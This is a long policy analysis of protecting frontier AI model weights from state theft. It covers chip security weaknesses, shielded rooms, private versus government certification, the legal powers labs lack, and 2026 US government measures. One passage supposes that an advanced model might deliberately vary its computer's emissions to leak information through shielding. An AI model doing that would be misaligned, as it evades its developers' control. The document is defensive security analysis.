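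However, the weights must still be readable while the chip is using them. Someone who steals the chip, or gets access to it inside the data centre, might try to read them from it. Tamper protection should detect the attempt and may erase the secrets.

These features reduce the number of people and machines a lab has to trust, but they also make the lab more dependent on the manufacturer. Someone who copies the chips' secret keys at the factory can make a fake chip look real, and someone who steals the manufacturer's signing key can make malicious software look approved.

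### Where today's chips fall short

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor, and their security guarantees exclude physical attacks. An attacker can exploit these two weaknesses together. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to tap the memory of servers with Intel and AMD processors. They extracted keys used for attestation, which let them undermine the assurances of NVIDIA's confidential computing that depend on those processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which is one reason the building's security also matters.

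Another weakness is that individually safe operations can be unsafe together. Suppose a chip runs only approved operations, including one that copies data within its protected memory and one that sends out the answer to a question. A hostile host that chooses the order might make the chip copy some of the weights to where the answer belongs, then send them out instead of the answer. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current chips lack a mechanism to prevent it.

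The draft describes two possible solutions. In a research design called Ascend-CC, the chip's own software checks that operations run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, a lab could merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. The second approach needs no cooperation from the chipmaker, but may complicate the lab's software. The draft leaves open whether either approach can handle everything labs do with their models, including training.

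### Why labs have to order years ahead

A lab can't add most of these features to a finished chip. At a stage called tape-out, the designers send their final layout to the factory, and changing the circuits after that means making a new version, so labs have to approach vendors early. Thiergart and colleagues also want labs to write the security features into purchase contracts. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for SL5. For a lab that wants to reach SL5 in 2028, the relevant designs may already be well advanced.

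Money gives a buyer some influence over hardware makers, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that buyers have less bargaining power because few companies sell the key hardware. A frontier lab is a huge customer, but many of NVIDIA's other customers probably care more about speed than about protection from a thief with laboratory equipment.

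Some labs can avoid this by designing their own accelerators, as Google does. Guo and Tomlinson report that model developers are increasingly doing so. These labs can choose their chips' security features, though they will probably still depend on outside factories and other companies' memory chips.

The draft also asks labs to use several suppliers where the market allows. This helps a lab keep working if one supplier fails, but it does not always help keep a model secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two brands has an independent 5% chance of containing a hidden weakness. If a lab encrypts a connection twice, with one brand of device after the other, an attacker has to defeat both, and the chance that both are weak is 0.25%. But if the lab runs the same model on two brands of accelerator, the attacker has to defeat only one, and the chance that at least one is weak is almost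 10%.

### What the government controls

Government agencies hold some hardware protections that a lab cannot simply order, such as anti-tamper technology. Nevo wants agencies to license this technology and proposes public funding to help manufacturers build it into ordinary products. He also wants a government body to run specialised test sites where experts try to break into AI hardware. This testing could help buyers who cannot inspect the designs themselves.

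A good argument against releasing the most sensitive methods is that the US military uses anti-tamper technology partly to protect weapons that fall into enemy hands. If the same method went into a commercial chip, a foreign service could buy a few and practise defeating it. Nevo also suggests that the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA fund new protections for AI hardware, which would avoid this problem. A rich lab could pay for similar research, so this part of the gap is largely a matter of money and time.

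Government and commercial encryption are easier to compare because a commercial alternative already exists. The NSA certifies "Type 1" devices to protect classified information. According to Curtiss-Wright, a maker of defence electronics, they are available to government users, their contractors and some federally sponsored outsiders. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages foreign arms sales, says the network encryptors are controlled items, even though they are unclassified without their secret keys. A lab with no government sponsor is therefore not allowed to buy one at any price.

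For connections between sites, the SL5 Task Force's draft accepts two commercial encryptors in series, from different manufacturers. Both must meet FIPS 140-3, a public US standard, at Level 3 or above. The draft describes Type 1 as a higher standard that may be preferable if the government cooperates, but it leaves open whether the commercial devices are sufficient.

The NSA lets agencies protect some classified information with two layers of commercial encryption, as long as they follow its approved designs. This is the best evidence that commercial products might be good enough, and the task force took its two-supplier rule from that programme. The ban on labs buying Type 1 devices may therefore matter less than it seems, although a lab copying the method would have no agency to approve its setup.

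Another restricted resource is the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme, which accredits companies to make chips for sensitive government systems. Private firms can use it only for government contracts. Thiergart and colleagues think it could help with some components. It would probably suit a small security chip better than a frontier accelerator, because it has traditionally used older manufacturing methods than the newest AI chips need.

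Intelligence about suppliers is much harder to replace. For decades, more than 100 governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, without knowing that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and had rigged many of its products. Some of those governments had capable intelligence services, so a lab's purchasing department would be unlikely to detect such a scheme.

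A company without such intelligence may also be unable to clear a supplier of suspicion. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards from the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. A lab that owned Supermicro servers had to decide whether to replace them, and only people who had seen the secret intelligence could give it the most useful advice.

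The government could also map the supply chain better. The draft standard would have labs pass their security rules down to their suppliers' suppliers and investigate companies up to three steps away. A distant supplier can ignore a customer it has never dealt with, but the Commerce Department can legally require American companies to answer surveys about their supply chains.

Nevo wants the department to track components from manufacture to deployment, including their shipping routes. IAPS wants governments to identify the Chinese-made components that AI data centres depend on and move their production elsewhere. A lab could use a map of the supply chain to find out where a part came from, but not whether someone had tampered with it.

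### Rooms that do not leak

Buildings seem easier to secure, because much of the rulebook for a SCIF, the government's type of secure room, is public and contractors sell what it requires. The task force's draft puts every system that can reach protected information inside a "Red Zone". The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with soundproofing and alarms, and it can have windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment inside the zone.

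The TEMPEST measures include metal shielding, which blocks radio emissions, and power conditioning, which stops an eavesdropper from learning anything useful from the electricity supply. The servers that hold the weights also go in shielded racks that cut a signal's strength by 100 decibels, letting out one ten-billionth of its power. Thiergart and colleagues say the racks also help because an advanced model might deliberately vary its computer's emissions to send information out.

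The draft is stricter than ordinary SCIF rules in one respect. It requires hardened, alarmed conduits for cables carrying traffic from the weight enclaves out of a Red Zone even if the traffic is encrypted, whereas SCIF rules require them only for unencrypted traffic.

A lab can buy a shielded room and measure how much signal escapes from it, but it is harder to learn how much is too much. That depends on what a foreign service's best receivers can pick up, and the government keeps some details of its TEMPEST standards secret. The draft doesn't settle how strong the rack shielding must be. The Foundation for American Innovation found that current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified settings, so a lab can't rely on normal commercial practice. It could make up for some of what it doesn't know by building more shielding than it may need,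 but construction would cost more.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include shielded facilities among the top-level measures for protecting research methods. Some of these measures may need government help. They advise labs that may someday need such protection to plan buildings and supply chain checks now. For shielding, the government's help might be mainly advice and inspection, since labs can buy the shielding itself.

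SCIF rules also fit AI data centres awkwardly. They were written mainly for rooms where people read, discuss and store secrets. A large AI data centre needs enormous power and cooling, and every pipe or cable that passes through a shielded wall could leak information. Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 may require updated rules.

The task force has started to draft one. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop on AI data centres lists a talk on "AI705", named after ICD 705, the directive that governs SCIFs. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which issues that directive, gave the opening remarks. The proposal has therefore reached people in the relevant part of the government, though that does not amount to an endorsement.

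### What a company's own certificate is worth

A lab can build a room to SCIF specifications, but only the government can accredit it as a SCIF. A government agency must need the room for its own classified work and sponsor it. An accrediting official then approves the plans, a government TEMPEST specialist decides which countermeasures the site needs, and the official accepts or rejects the finished room. The task force's draft gives the accrediting official's role to the company's own security chief.

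The resulting certificate could provide a lot of information about the building itself. Engineers can measure how much signal passes through a wall, time the guards' response to an alarm and photograph the inside of a ceiling before the builders close it. If the company keeps these records, another expert can check them. The company's security chief may also know the site better than a visiting official.

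If the measurements are bad and the company has already spent billions on the building, a security chief who refuses to sign may delay an important training run and anger the person who sets their pay. Aviation has had a similar problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation later found conflicts of interest in the certification arrangement. The FAA could at least inspect Boeing's work and take back the authority it had delegated, but nobody has that power over a lab's private certificate.

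A lab could reduce the conflict of interest by hiring an outside firm, perhaps with retired SCIF inspectors on its staff, and promising to publish whether the site passed. But the retired inspectors would have no access to current intelligence. Unlike the lab's security chief, a government official can ask other agencies whether a foreign intelligence service has rented the office across the road or placed someone with the building contractor.

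A private certificate also does not let a lab keep classified information on site. Agencies normally accept one another's accredited SCIFs, but they have no reason to accept a room a company has approved for itself. A lab might spend heavily on a Red Zone and still have to send its security chief elsewhere for a classified briefing.

Official approval does not guarantee safety either, and IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. Thiergart and colleagues list as unresolved whether private certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government certification. On present evidence, certification can show that a company built its facility to the required standard, but it is much less useful for determining whether a foreign intelligence service has already found a way in.

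### The missing standard

Whoever signs the certificate also needs a standard to judge the site against. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner, and found that the standards were written for different conditions. For example, security at ordinary data centres concentrates on traffic entering and leaving, but during training most traffic moves between accelerators inside the building, often too fast for normal monitoring tools to inspect.

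The standards also don't adequately cover checkpoints, the portable copies of the model that a lab saves during training in case something fails. The foundation concluded that labs must either treat these sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own rules, with no consistent way to show that the rules work. It recommends adapting existing standards, as the SL5 Task Force is doing.

NIST's July 2026 draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, builds on the agency's earlier work on scientific supercomputers. Guo and Tomlinson recommend hardware roots of trust and confidential computing, which protects data while a processor uses it. They also suggest that some high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves. They agree that AI data centres lack established security standards, but their draft covers only the computing systems. A separate effort will deal with the buildings, supply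 chain and staff, so the draft gives little help with shielding a room or deciding who may approve it.

The SL5 Task Force has shown that writing a standard doesn't require secret powers, but a government standard would have advantages. IAPS argues that officials could cite it in purchasing and export rules, and that companies could use it to show insurers and customers how secure they are. Agencies that know how states attack could also correct a weak requirement without explaining exactly what was wrong with it.

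### Government-owned data centres

When RAND (2024) defined the five security levels, it concentrated on what labs could do themselves and left government action aside. Nevo later proposed that the government should own some of the most secure data centres. He thinks private companies are unlikely to build such a data centre without government support.

His plan begins with a feasibility study that would cover existing government and commercial sites. The Defense or Energy Department would then support small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not train new ones. The pilots would test equipment, train staff and handle sensitive government work. In an emergency, they could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need much stronger protection than its developer had planned.

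If the pilots succeeded, one of the two departments would lead construction of full-scale SL5 sites, which Nevo estimates would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and run them jointly with private partners, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. At Los Alamos, for example, the government owns the site and a contractor manages it.

Public ownership could remove several obstacles. Officials could accredit the building, install NSA-certified encryption, and use secret anti-tamper equipment without putting it on the market, where foreign intelligence services could buy it. But the accelerators would still come from the same factories, and the government would have to wait for better chips like everyone else.

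A more recent study, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), is more optimistic. It concludes that proven technologies are sufficient today to build SL5 sites that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the designs of the most important components do what they should.

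These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and very few visitors. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. Researchers who train new models change their software constantly, so they could hardly work under the same restrictions. A lab may therefore be able to protect a finished model long before it can protect its work on the next one. This is compatible with Nevo's claim that no existing facility can both defend frontier systems and make full use of them.

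A lab in a government building would also have to decide how far to trust the government, since it might worry that officials would copy its model. Guo and Tomlinson describe a similar dilemma in shared data centres, where a model's owner needs to protect it from sabotage and the operator needs to protect the site from tenants' malicious code. If better accelerators kept the weights encrypted everywhere outside the chip and resisted physical attack, a lab could use the building without letting government staff read its model, though they could still turn off the power.

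## Legal powers firms lack and how government can lend them

A government site can protect a lab with legal powers as well as strong walls. At the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, contractors' guards can make arrests and the department can bring down drones. A lab in an office park would break federal law if it jammed a drone's radio link, even to protect valuable secrets. Labs cannot buy these powers, but a lab may not need most of them itself if it can quickly reach an official who has them.

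### Search, surveillance and arrest

A lab has wide freedom to investigate on its own property. It can search company laptops, film its corridors and, if it has told staff that it monitors its network, read what they send over it. It loses most of this freedom outside its property. Breaking into an employee's flat to search it would be a crime, and under the federal Wiretap Act, intercepting someone's private calls can lead to five years in prison.

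With a judge's approval, the FBI can search homes and secretly watch people it suspects of working for a foreign power. To search a home, agents generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. To watch a suspected foreign agent, they can ask a special court for permission under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). They don't have to wait until a theft has happened.

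Without these powers, a lab may see an engineer download 400 files and never learn who receives them.

The lack of arrest powers is a smaller problem for a lab. California, for instance, lets a private citizen detain someone who has committed a felony if the citizen promptly hands that person over to the authorities. A lab that wrongly detained someone could be sued for false imprisonment, so it would usually do better to call the police.

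A lab therefore mainly needs a fast response from the FBI. The law allows this in an emergency, when the attorney general can approve FISA surveillance immediately, as long as the government applies to the court within seven days. Delay is more likely while the lab is persuading agents that its suspicions are strong enough. The lab can shorten that stage by keeping good logs and hiring people who know what a judge will want to see.

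Two laws also let a company borrow official powers. A 2001 amendment to the Wiretap Act allows the owner of a computer to invite investigators to monitor an intruder without a wiretap order. The amendment excludes people who have a contract to use the computer, so it covers hackers but not employees. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can ask a judge, without telling the suspect, to have officers seize stolen material before it spreads. Judges can grant this only in extraordinary circumstances. A seizure might recover a laptop containing a training method, but the engineer who took it would still remember the method.

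### Breaking into an attacker's systems

Suppose a lab sees its model weights moving to a rented server in Ohio. Its engineers might know the server's address, and even a flaw that would let them in, but they cannot legally log in and delete the files. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. It has no exception for victims recovering their own data, but it does exempt lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

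The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies a clearer right to defend their own networks and those of others who consent, but its definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that breaks into someone else's computer or substantially harms it. A lab can fill its own network with fake weights to mislead a thief, but it can't pursue the thief onto another machine. Congress set the act to expire in 2025 and then extended it for short periods, so companies have been less certain about what it allows than about what the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids.

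Some US legislators have tried to legalise hacking back. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which members of the House introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let a victim who had notified the FBI enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack. Its sponsors said victims could also destroy stolen files. Congress did not pass it, and even if it had, the act could not have protected a lab from prosecution in Germany for breaking into a German server.

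The best argument for hacking back is that the victim often notices first and knows which files are its own. After Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009, the company's engineers reportedly got into a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source. They found signs that the hackers had attacked more than 30 other companies.

A capable state will route its attack through other people's machines, so a lab that hacks back might damage a hospital's server. Deleting stolen files is also unlikely to undo a theft. If the thieves have made five copies and the lab has an independent 80% chance of finding and deleting each, it has only about a 33% chance of deleting them all. Once a copy reaches a computer with no internet connection, hacking back can hardly help.

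Companies and agencies can already disrupt attackers lawfully, though slowly. Since 2010, Microsoft has been asking courts for control of internet domains that criminals use. In 2021, after hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers, the FBI obtained a warrant to remove the hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers. The Justice Department announced the operation six weeks after Microsoft published a fix.

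Six weeks is reasonable for cleaning up after an attack but far too long for stopping a file in transit. Even a lab with permission to hack back would often be too late. SL5 requires limits on outgoing traffic, which work before the weights leave and which a lab can install without anyone's permission. If the attacker's server is in Shanghai, the lab can probably help most by telling the agencies where it is and letting them decide what to do.

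### Drones and armed attackers

A drone can photograph a site, carry a radio receiver close to a building, or land on the roof with equipment to attack the wireless network. In 2022 a security researcher described a rooftop attack of this kind on an American investment firm.

Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so someone who shoots one down could face up to 20 years in prison. Communications law bans jammers. A lab can generally watch for drones with cameras and radar, but some devices that read a drone's signals may break wiretap laws.

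Congress has made exceptions for the Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security departments, and in December 2025 it extended the power to stop drones to trained state and local police. This helps, but a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers a kilometre in just over a minute, so calling the police is of little use. Either someone with the power to stop the drone must already be on site, or the building must be protected against what the drone can do. Shielded walls and a ban on wireless devices already provide much of the protection needed against eavesdropping, but little against explosives.

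A state seems unlikely to steal a model by armed raid when it can try bribery or hacking, though sabotage during a war is more plausible. California lets licensed guards carry guns, but they can generally use deadly force only to protect people, not property. Federal law also bars most private owners from having machine guns made after 1986. In 2005 Congress let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorise guards at nuclear plants to carry such weapons despite that ban and any state law against them.

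The commission's rules require a plant to have at least ten armed responders available, and inspectors test them with mock attacks. But operators do not have to design their plants to withstand attacks by an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government, because defending against a foreign military remains the state's job. SL5 differs from the nuclear industry's rules in that it asks a private company to resist a foreign state. To prepare for an armed attack, a lab would need, as the plants have, enough guards to delay the attackers and an agreement about who will come to help and how soon.

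### Punishing a foreign state

The US government can expel a foreign diplomat without giving a reason, freeze assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 and restrict exports to companies that benefit from theft. A lab can publicly accuse a foreign government, but the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 will usually protect that government from a lawsuit.

In July 2020 the United States closed China's consulate in Houston, which officials called a centre of spying and intellectual property theft. China responded by closing the American consulate in Chengdu. A law that took effect in 2023 also requires the president to sanction foreigners responsible for significant thefts of American trade secrets, although the president can waive the sanctions.

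Quick access to officials helps less with deterrence, which depends on what the foreign service expects before it begins. The expected punishment may also be too small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stolen model is worth $10 billion to a state and the theft carries a 10% chance of sanctions costing it $20 billion. The expected punishment is only $2 billion, so the theft looks worthwhile. A lab can raise the expected punishment a little by keeping evidence that helps identify the thief.

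Earlier experience with China does not show clearly whether the threat of sanctions deters hacking. In 2015, as the Obama administration prepared sanctions, President Xi Jinping promised that China would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets. The security firm FireEye later reported far fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun a year before the promise, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The threat may have worked for a while, but a lab that expects to be a target for decades needs a policy that works for longer.

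### How a government can lend its powers

The government could help with search, surveillance and hacking without giving a company any new power. Stopping drones on site or running government-style background checks might require new law. A classified contract can't provide either power, though it is the established way to bring a company into the government's security system.

Such a contract covers only the government's work. An agency could bring a model under it by, for example, paying for a version trained on classified data. The ordinary commercial version would still be outside the contract, and a spy might be satisfied with stealing that version.

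Voluntary partnerships cover more of a lab's own work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in a blog post that agencies could do a good deal under existing law. When agencies can't share intelligence without exposing a source, they can still share what they have learned from running secure facilities. They already work with labs on other risks. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers.

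CSET also pointed to organisations that could carry warnings between the government and the labs. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, run by the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, has already held exercises on AI incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could give agencies one point of contact instead of six. A bipartisan Senate group went further and suggested creating an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, like those other industries already use to exchange threat reports. None of these bodies would let a company do anything the law now forbids, but they could help labs respond sooner after an agency discovers a threat.

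Congress could instead give powers to private staff, as it has done before. Federal law lets police officers who are employed by a railway and commissioned by a state enforce the law in other states where the railway owns property. Stanford University, near several labs, has campus officers who get their police powers from the county sheriff. A lab could ask for a similar arrangement, although local voters might object to an AI company having its own police force.

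An exemption for designated sites would be closer to the nuclear model. Congress could open FBI records to certain labs for vetting or let their guards stop drones, and in return a regulator could inspect them. Deciding whom to designate would be difficult, because a reactor stays in one place for decades, while a lab may train a model in Texas, run it in Virginia and rent extra computers in Ohio. A rule based on site would have to cover every place the weights are held, and one based on company size might miss a small supplier with access to them.

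Public ownership could provide many of the powers at once, because the government can already post guards and maintain secure rooms at its own sites. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centres, but a company that only leases land there doesn't automatically get the protection that the department gives its nuclear material. The lease or a new law would have to specify who guards the building and what they may do.

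### What Washington has ordered, offered and done

In June 2026 President Trump signed two documents that bear on these routes. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly about how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, is mainly about AI and hacking. Congress has also addressed the security of AI in its intelligence authorization acts, which set policy for the intelligence agencies.

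| Text | What it orders officials to do | What it offers labs | What is publicly known to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum NSPM-11 | Develop partnerships with willing companies by 3 October 2026 | Possible help with warnings, vetting, testing and data centres | Neither the agencies nor the labs appear to have announced one |
| Executive order of 2 June | Design a voluntary framework for reviewing models | A government assessment of a model's hacking abilities before release | Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it |
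| AI Security Playbook provision | Write guidance on protecting advanced AI and consult developers | Advice | Unclear |

The memorandum comes closest to providing what the labs lack. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships to help secure the most advanced American AI. The help "may include" threat intelligence, assistance with vetting, joint red-team exercises, security research that companies can't do alone and support like that given to defence contractors. Officials therefore had to form the partnerships but could leave out any of these kinds of help, and a lab could refuse the whole offer.

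The clause doesn't name the FBI among the agencies that must form partnerships, although the bureau leads counterintelligence inside the United States. It can still help labs, as it did at OpenAI. But a lab that partnered with the NSA would need a separate arrangement with the FBI, which can search homes and make arrests.

The memorandum may also leave a gap in intelligence collection. In the 2024 memorandum it replaced, the Biden administration told officials to review intelligence priorities so that agencies would get better at spotting foreign threats to the American AI industry. The new one requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise foreign AI technologies and policies that threaten the United States. That could reveal what a Chinese company is building but not whom Chinese intelligence is trying to recruit in San Francisco. A classified annex, due within 90 days, might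 cover this, and agencies may have kept the earlier priorities.

Two other clauses could affect labs with government contracts. One calls for a plan to build high-security AI computing sites, for the national security agencies' own use and only if Congress provides the money. Under the other, agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies. A lab could lose its clearances this way over a dispute unrelated to spying. Officials can make exceptions for up to a year, and the memorandum lists threat intelligence sharing as a possible reason.

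The memorandum gives no company a right to demand any of this help in court. It also does not change the CFAA or the law on drones, which only Congress can amend.

On 4 October, the day after the deadline for the partnerships, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the Director of National Intelligence would lead it, with the vice-president and treasury secretary among its members. That might give labs one senior person to call. But Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the force had no visible role for CISA, the agency behind one of the main existing channels for warnings.

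### The executive order and its secret framework

The June executive order mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries only in its opening statement of policy. The sections that assign tasks to officials deal mostly with software flaws, the hacking abilities of new models and the government's own networks. A new clearinghouse for software flaws could help a lab indirectly by getting dangerous flaws fixed sooner.

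One section deals directly with hacking law, telling the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and other criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers. That might deter some of a lab's attackers, but the section doesn't single out theft from labs or permit them to hack back.

Reviews under the voluntary framework can last up to 30 days, and the order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk during that time. These protections matter because each extra person or system with access to a model gives a thief another possible way to steal it. But they cover only the risks of the review itself and don't oblige an agency to help with the lab's other security.

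The finished framework may go further. Fortune (2026), partly citing Axios, reported that labs or officials would hold submitted models in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit employees' use of them. If labs had to build those environments themselves, the framework could push them to improve their defences. Even then, the rules would cover only some models for a few weeks and would not protect research methods.

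Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the White House's framework for evaluating AI models. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. In September, a coalition asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). On 13 October it was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed even which models it covered as an open question.

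Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered" and helps develop the classified test behind that decision. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The agency may also learn what is worth protecting at a lab when it sees the lab's models, but the order does not require it to warn the lab if it learns that someone is trying to steal them.

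The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the same official should not both set the standard and judge the models. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, independent organisations such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that work mainly for the government. They already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI labs for money. The proposal is about testing models, but the same centres could also inspect a lab's defences. Their security-cleared staff might use secret intelligence to assess a building's defences and give the lab only their recommendations.

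Other agreements from 2026 have less to do with protecting labs. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI centre examine models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In September, six companies signed a White House accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Duball described as a four-point safety plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

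*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the accord's steps included stronger internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The auditor might check a lab's security, but it would have no more access to state secrets than the lab has.

### Where Congress comes in

A president can offer voluntary help without a new law, but would need Congress's authority to impose a general licensing system. Just Security argued soon after the June order that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits for AI models that lacked a plausible basis in statute. The order rules out compulsory licences. Congress would probably also have to authorise a general rule requiring every lab to reach SL5, because judges have become less willing to find major new powers for agencies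 in old laws.

In practice, the government can pressure a company without such a rule. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the framework is voluntary "in name only", since the administration had already used export controls against Anthropic. It calls for Congress to set clear limits on the president's power to restrict models, with access to the courts. A law on lab security would benefit from similar limits, and could state both what officials can demand and what help a lab can expect.

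Congress has taken smaller steps through its intelligence authorization acts. The act for 2025 directed the NSA to give its AI Security Center a basis in law, with tasks that included issuing guidance on defending AI systems against attack and advising defence contractors. The June memorandum uses the same centre for partnerships with companies.

The later AI Security Playbook deals more directly with theft. According to ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with security clearances, the provision mandates a framework for protecting advanced AI from theft, espionage and misuse. The framework's subjects include model weights, insider threats, clearance decisions and counterintelligence. The provision also requires the Director of National Intelligence to consult AI developers and federally funded research centres.

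ClearanceJobs illustrates the plan with an imaginary government programme that builds AI in a highly secure environment. The programme's cleared engineers would work for the government, so their clearances would raise none of the difficulties that a commercial lab faces. A commercial lab could still learn from a playbook which protections officials consider necessary against a top state, but it would then have to persuade an agency to provide the ones it can't buy.

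## How well government help works and what it costs the labs

An agency that agrees to help a lab may do it badly, and the lab may lose time, staff or independence by accepting the help. The government protects its own secrets with clearances, guarded buildings and classified intelligence, and its record gives some idea of how well these work.

### What the government has lost

One of the worst thefts was from the clearance system. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most federal background investigations, discovered that hackers had copied its files. American officials blamed China. The files covered 19.7 million people who had applied for an investigation and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses and partners, according to an OPM statement kept by HSDL, an online homeland security library. Some of the files contained notes from investigators' interviews.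 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that this theft and an earlier one at OPM together affected 22.1 million people.

That September, OPM (2015) said the hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, up from its earlier count of about 1.1 million. The victims cannot change their fingerprints as they could a stolen password.

The theft matters to labs because a clearance questionnaire lists a person's debts, foreign relatives and past troubles, which is much of what a recruiter for a foreign intelligence service wants to know. If the government vetted the people who guard model weights, a thief could learn from its files whom to approach and how. Private vetting doesn't remove the problem, since a lab using the SenL framework would hold similar questionnaires on its own computers.

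Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance and spent about a year posting classified documents on the chat service Discord. He pleaded guilty to six counts under the Espionage Act, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years, as MCAC's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* reports.

Teixeira's colleagues had seen warning signs. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit failed to act properly after at least four security incidents, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure* lists other causes, including poor supervision of the night shift and a failure to pass on results from clearance investigations. People had also confused being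 allowed to use a classified system with needing to read what was on it. Commanders disciplined 15 people.

In 2016 the CIA lost something more like model weights when Joshua Schulte, one of its software engineers, copied much of its collection of hacking tools. WikiLeaks began publishing them the next year. Internal reviewers could only estimate that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. They found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. They admitted that if a foreign state had taken the tools without publishing them, the CIA might still have been unaware of the theft.

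### The Warner statement

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), Senator Mark Warner described what sounded like a much larger failure. Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He named General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, as his source.

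The agencies were testing their own systems through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos so they can find and fix software flaws, but the remark soon turned into a rumour that an AI had hacked the NSA. An unnamed US official confirmed the tests in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

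Shashank Joshi, whose article in The Economist helped to spread the quotation, wrote that it would be a mistake to read it literally. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, he thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted not adding caveats. Security advisers quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) also urged calm, and recommended that organisations with old or custom-built systems isolate them better now and plan to replace them later.

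Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of new models, so he had a reason to choose the most alarming version. The official's version still gives reason to doubt that a classified network is a safe place for a model. But the official confirmed only that Mythos could find flaws, and a thief would also have to use one and get the secrets out without setting off an alarm. The agencies also learned about those flaws with a lab's help, whereas most proposals describe the government helping the labs.

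### With help and without it

Supporters of partnership can reply that the failures show how hard it is to protect secrets. If agencies with cleared staff, guarded buildings and their own spies still lose secrets, a lab without those advantages will presumably do worse.

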